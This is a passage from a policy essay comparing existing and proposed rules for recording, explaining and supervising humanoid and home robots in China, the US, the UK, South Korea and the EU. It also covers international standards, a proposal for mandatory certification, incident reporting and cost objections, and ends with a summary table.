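Two of the privacy rules could hinder oversight. If an owner scraps the robot after an accident, the duty to destroy its data would also require destroying the evidence, unless the standard exempts incident records. Automatic protection in private settings could blank the video that a remote operator relies on. The drafters could let the robot keep measuring distances to people while it withholds the images.

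### Codes, frameworks and guidelines already in place

Chinese humanoids began to receive identity codes before the ethics proposal. In May 2026, a technical committee under the industry ministry launched a platform that tracks humanoids from development to recycling, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). An accompanying specification gives each robot a 29-character code. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) reports that the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots by June. China made over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, so many were probably still outside the scheme.

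The specification requires companies to register every humanoid sold or used in China. Anyone who replaces a key component needs authorisation, and must then link the robot to its code again and retest it. Xinhua's account mentions retesting only for components. The rule would be useful for software too, because a new version of the robot's control policy can change what it does near a child far more than a new wrist motor can.

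Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, told Xinhua that without real-time, trustworthy data it is hard to tell whether misuse or a defect caused an accident. That is a good argument for recording the robot's behavior, which an identity code doesn't do.

The specification has less legal force than its wording suggests. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* lists it as a sector standard, and sector standards are voluntary under Chinese law. But in November 2026 the ministry published draft measures that would require such a code on every type of robot, in a format set by a national standard, GB/T 48541-2026. IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026) explains that GB/T standards are voluntary but become binding in practice once an administrative rule refers to them. Both the measures and the standard were still in consultation.

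SESEC, which reports on Chinese standards for European readers, also describes the framework that the committee released in February 2026. The framework sorts standards into six areas, including safety and ethics, and came with a first list of 52 standards. It is a plan for writing rules and imposes no duties by itself. Work on some of the standards most relevant to oversight had barely begun. General requirements for trustworthy embodied intelligence were being drafted, and a project to grade how intelligent such systems are had been dropped. In August, the ministry published a draft guide with a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua.

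The first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and RFID World's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) notes that they are voluntary. They mostly set minimum abilities. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of the figures:

- The robot updates its reading of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second.
- It recalculates its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds.
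- One arm grips rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and fragile or soft ones at least 85%.
- Near people, it should walk at no more than 0.5 metres a second.

The walking speed limit is a recommendation in a voluntary standard, although the newspaper calls it a "red line". It applies only to the legs, so an arm could still swing faster. A robot that fails to pick up one pan in ten would still meet the grip figure. None of these figures requires a robot to record data, since it can update its posture 200 times a second without storing any of the readings.

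The science ministry's ethics guidelines for humanoid research, also from 2026, deal with what developers train robots to do. According to Head Topics, the guidelines say that robots for children, elderly people and disabled people should include measures against excessive dependence and emotional manipulation, and that developers must not optimise for longer use or deeper attachment. To check what a robot was optimised for, an inspector would have to see what the developer rewarded in training, because a robot that seems charming may simply be good at its job.

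*Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), an overview by the law firm Freshfields, lists municipal regulation of embodied AI among the Chinese measures in force, but describes Hangzhou's tiered classification of products and services as still in development. If Hangzhou ties the tiers to risk, a robot that handles hot pans around children should be in a higher tier than one that folds towels.

### Who could act in the United States?

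The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Freshfields. The agency that regulates a robot depends on the robot's use. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates automated vehicles. A home robot would come under the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and a warehouse robot under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

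OSHA can act without a specific rule on humanoids, because employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. A warehouse that let a balancing robot work next to staff without a barrier might breach that duty. But the duty falls on the employer, so OSHA can't use it to make the manufacturer keep logs.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall. Companies must also tell it promptly if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury. A manufacturer whose robot burned a child might therefore have to report the accident even if the robot complied with every specific rule. The EU's Machinery Regulation wouldn't require a report about a compliant robot, so the US may protect children better than the EU on this point.

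US state AI laws mostly address problems other than the oversight of robots. California's SB 53 applies to developers of large frontier models. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with transparency rules for automated decisions, which apply from January 2027. California's privacy regulations give consumers notice and a right to opt out when businesses use automated technology to make significant decisions about them. A robot's choice of where to put a pan is unlikely to count as such a decision, even if it affects a child's safety. An executive order of December 2025 proposed overriding state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but Freshfields reports that no such override had become law by July 2026.

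The closest federal model for supervising robots is AV STEP, a proposed programme for automated vehicles. According to Perlo and colleagues, it would require manufacturers to share how they trained their vehicles in simulation, where the vehicles are meant to operate and how people oversee them. The researchers suggest extending the programme to other robots, but say it is unclear which agency would be in charge.

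### Britain and South Korea

Britain also relies mainly on existing regulators, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is an exception. It creates two roles, the Authorised Self-Driving Entity and the operator of a vehicle with no user in charge. Perlo and colleagues explain that the companies in these roles, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, take over the driver's legal responsibility while the vehicle drives itself. An equivalent for home robots would establish whom a family should call after an accident. It would be harder to introduce, because traffic law already gave drivers duties that a company could take over, whereas no law assigns comparable duties to someone clearing a kitchen table.

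British rules require a drone to be able to return safely to the ground if a system fails or it loses communication. A similar requirement would suit home robots. For example, a kitchen robot holding a pan would have to be able to set it down safely if the same thing happened.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in 2026 and requires human oversight, continuing risk assessment and transparency for "high-impact" AI. The law firm Freshfields expects this category to include robots in healthcare and critical infrastructure. A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital might therefore need a human overseer, while one that clears tables in a home probably would not. Vietnam has a similar law, which also requires providers to have high-risk systems evaluated and to register the results in a national database.

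### What international standards can contribute

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, received a new edition in 2025. Perlo and colleagues describe it as guidance on assessing risks, reducing them through controls and stopping functions, and certifying safe designs. The standard has long required strict supervision when an engineer guides an arm from inside the safety fence. The engineer holds a three-position switch that stops the arm if they let go or squeeze hard, and the arm can't exceed 25 centimetres a second. This is the standard's best-developed form of supervision, but it doesn't transfer to the home, because a robot that worked only while a parent held a switch would save the parent no time.

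ISO 13482 is a standard for service robots, such as those that might work in a kitchen. Perlo and colleagues say it emphasises reliable sensors, managing uncertainty, and using several kinds of sensor to verify decisions. For example, a robot might check a pan with a heat sensor before lifting it.

Aaron Prather's IEEE study group on humanoids recommends where new standards are needed. It organised its work around classification, stability and interaction with people, which includes displays and signals of intent. The group's report is advice to standards bodies, and manufacturers don't have to follow it.

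Perlo and colleagues think standards such as the IEEE 7000 series, which includes the transparency standard IEEE 7001, have limited impact because they are voluntary. Companies can ignore them, but a voluntary standard can gain force if a regulation refers to it, as China's draft measures do, or if a hospital writes it into a purchase contract. OSHA inspectors can also cite it as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, and a court may compare a manufacturer's conduct with the standard's recommendations. IEEE 7001 could gain force in all these ways, but only if regulators and buyers specify a level, because a robot that meets level 1 may record very little.

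### The case for mandatory certification

Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety tests and certification before the public can use robots of this kind. Their argument has four premises:

1. Robots that run on learned models can injure people directly, either by accident or because somebody has manipulated the model.
2. Existing rules suit older or narrower technologies. Car rules assume roads, and consumer-safety laboratories test materials and locking mechanisms.
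3. Engineers can't test every situation a robot will meet in homes and streets, so evidence of safety has to be statistical.
4. Companies are under pressure to sell quickly, and technical remedies often arrive only after a problem has become widespread.

If all four are true, an independent party should test the robots before they are sold. Each certified robot would have a "model card" that describes its training data, its results on safety benchmarks, its safety measures and the settings it is designed for. Governments could then restrict the robot to those settings and audit its manufacturer. Requirements would depend on risk, so a robot toy would face fewer tests than a driverless limousine.

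The potential for injury is hard to dispute, and the claim that existing rules fall short is mostly sound. But Perlo and colleagues are wrong to call the rules on keeping safety data contradictory. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep the data for one year and the AI Act for at least six months, so a company that keeps it for a year satisfies both.

The certification that Perlo and colleagues propose needs statistical evidence, but they acknowledge that few reliable benchmarks for such robots exist. A certificate would also hold only for conditions like those in the test. If certification became mandatory now, laboratories would have to use existing tests, such as measuring the share of objects a robot grips successfully. A robot could then be certified without being tested on how it moves a pan when a child is nearby. Governments should therefore pay for the missing tests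 first, which Perlo and colleagues also recommend.

They ask whether liability should fall on the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the original manufacturer, and what happens when a new model runs on old hardware. They favour naming a responsible entity in advance, as Britain does for cars. The EU's new product liability rules already settle part of the question by making software providers liable for defective components. But those rules work through lawsuits, whereas a named entity would also give the family somebody to contact on the day of the accident.

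EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in important automated decisions. Perlo and colleagues suggest that governments could ban robots where such intervention is impractical, or define the situations in which people lose that right. A ban that covered every fast movement would be too broad, but a ban makes more sense for slower choices, such as whether a care robot may restrain a patient.

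### Incident reports and continuous monitoring

Certification can't catch a danger that appears only after years of use. Suppose a robot injures someone once in 100,000 tasks and does 20 tasks a day. One family would expect an injury about every 14 years and have no reason to suspect a pattern, but 10,000 homes would have two injuries a day between them. Only someone who receives reports from all those homes can discover the rate, and a manufacturer that discovers it first has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

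American road safety rules are a precedent for reporting robot incidents. They require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving to the federal agency. The Cruise case showed that a company may leave out the worst part of an event, so a robot report should come with the underlying log and a list of software changes since the last approval. A robot incident is harder to define than a crash, but a workable definition could include any injury that needs medical treatment, any unexpected contact with a person, and any time a robot falls or drops a load near someone. Reports also need to include how many hours the fleet worked or how many tasks it completed, since ten injuries in a thousand tasks call for a different response than ten in a billion.

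Perlo and colleagues want clearer rules on monitoring after deployment, including live monitoring of robots' data. They ask whether users, governments or a private body should do the monitoring. A home robot could send counts of its stops, alarms and contacts, and keep its video locked unless there is an incident. Whoever monitors the robot could then see a sudden rise in contacts after an update without watching video from inside the home.

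### Objections to new rules

Cost is a reasonable worry for small companies. Suppose a regulator requires the 2,500 hours of testing needed to show that a dangerous event happens in fewer than one task in 10,000. A technician at $40 an hour would cost $100,000. That adds $10 per robot for a company that sells 10,000 and $1,000 for one that sells 100. A one-off cost of $1,000 is tolerable on a robot priced at $20,000. If the smaller company had to repeat the tests for monthly updates, the yearly cost would be $12,000 per robot, which could put it out of business. A public test laboratory would help, as would requiring the full tests only after a measured change in behaviour near people.

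E Lei of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, which led the drafting of China's motion-control standard, argues in Beijing Daily that early standards can point companies in a workable direction without restricting how they build robots. This is plausible for shared interfaces but less so for requirements that assume a particular design, which can be set too early. For example, Perlo and colleagues want black boxes to keep a robot's sensor input and, "if possible", its reasoning from the minutes before an accident. Requiring sensor input to be kept would still make sense for almost any future robot, but the same requirement for written reasoning would miss models that don't write any and could give false confidence in models whose text doesn't drive their movements.

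The strength of the surveillance objection depends heavily on what the rules require. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that a black box gives intruders another way to steal data. They also suggest remote identification like that of American drones, which broadcast their identity and location. This is useful on a pavement, where a frightened passer-by may want to know who operates a robot. Inside a home, the broadcast would tell strangers which families own an expensive robot, so an identification rule should not apply there.

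Some people may feel that existing product law is enough. It applies to robots nobody has thought of yet and gives manufacturers a financial reason to prevent injuries. Perlo and colleagues object that relying on it could also discourage useful robots, because companies can't predict how courts will treat them. Product law also works much better alongside a recording duty, because courts depend on records. This makes recording the easiest of these proposals to defend, even for people who want few new rules.

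| Jurisdiction or body | What must be recorded, explained or interruptible | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, ethics standard | Robot identifies itself and carries an unalterable code; user can switch off emotional mode | Proposed project; text unwritten |
| China, lifecycle specification | Identity code, registration, retest after key parts change | Published; voluntary |
| China, identity code measures | A code on every type of robot | Draft; would bind companies |
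| China, first six national standards | Minimum abilities; walking speed of at most 0.5 m/s near people | Voluntary, from 1 April 2027 |
| United States | Companies report hazardous consumer products; employers control recognised workplace hazards | Binding, but not specific to robots |
| United Kingdom | A company takes over the driver's responsibility in self-driving cars | Act passed in 2024; vehicles only |
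| South Korea | Human oversight, risk assessment and transparency for high-impact AI | In force |
| European Union | Safety logs, planned actions, emergency stop and remote supervision, depending on the machine | Applies from 20 January 2027; coverage of home robots disputed |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | Stopping functions for industrial robots; sensor checks on decisions for service robots | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them |
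| Perlo and colleagues | Model card, black box, monitoring after deployment | Research proposal |
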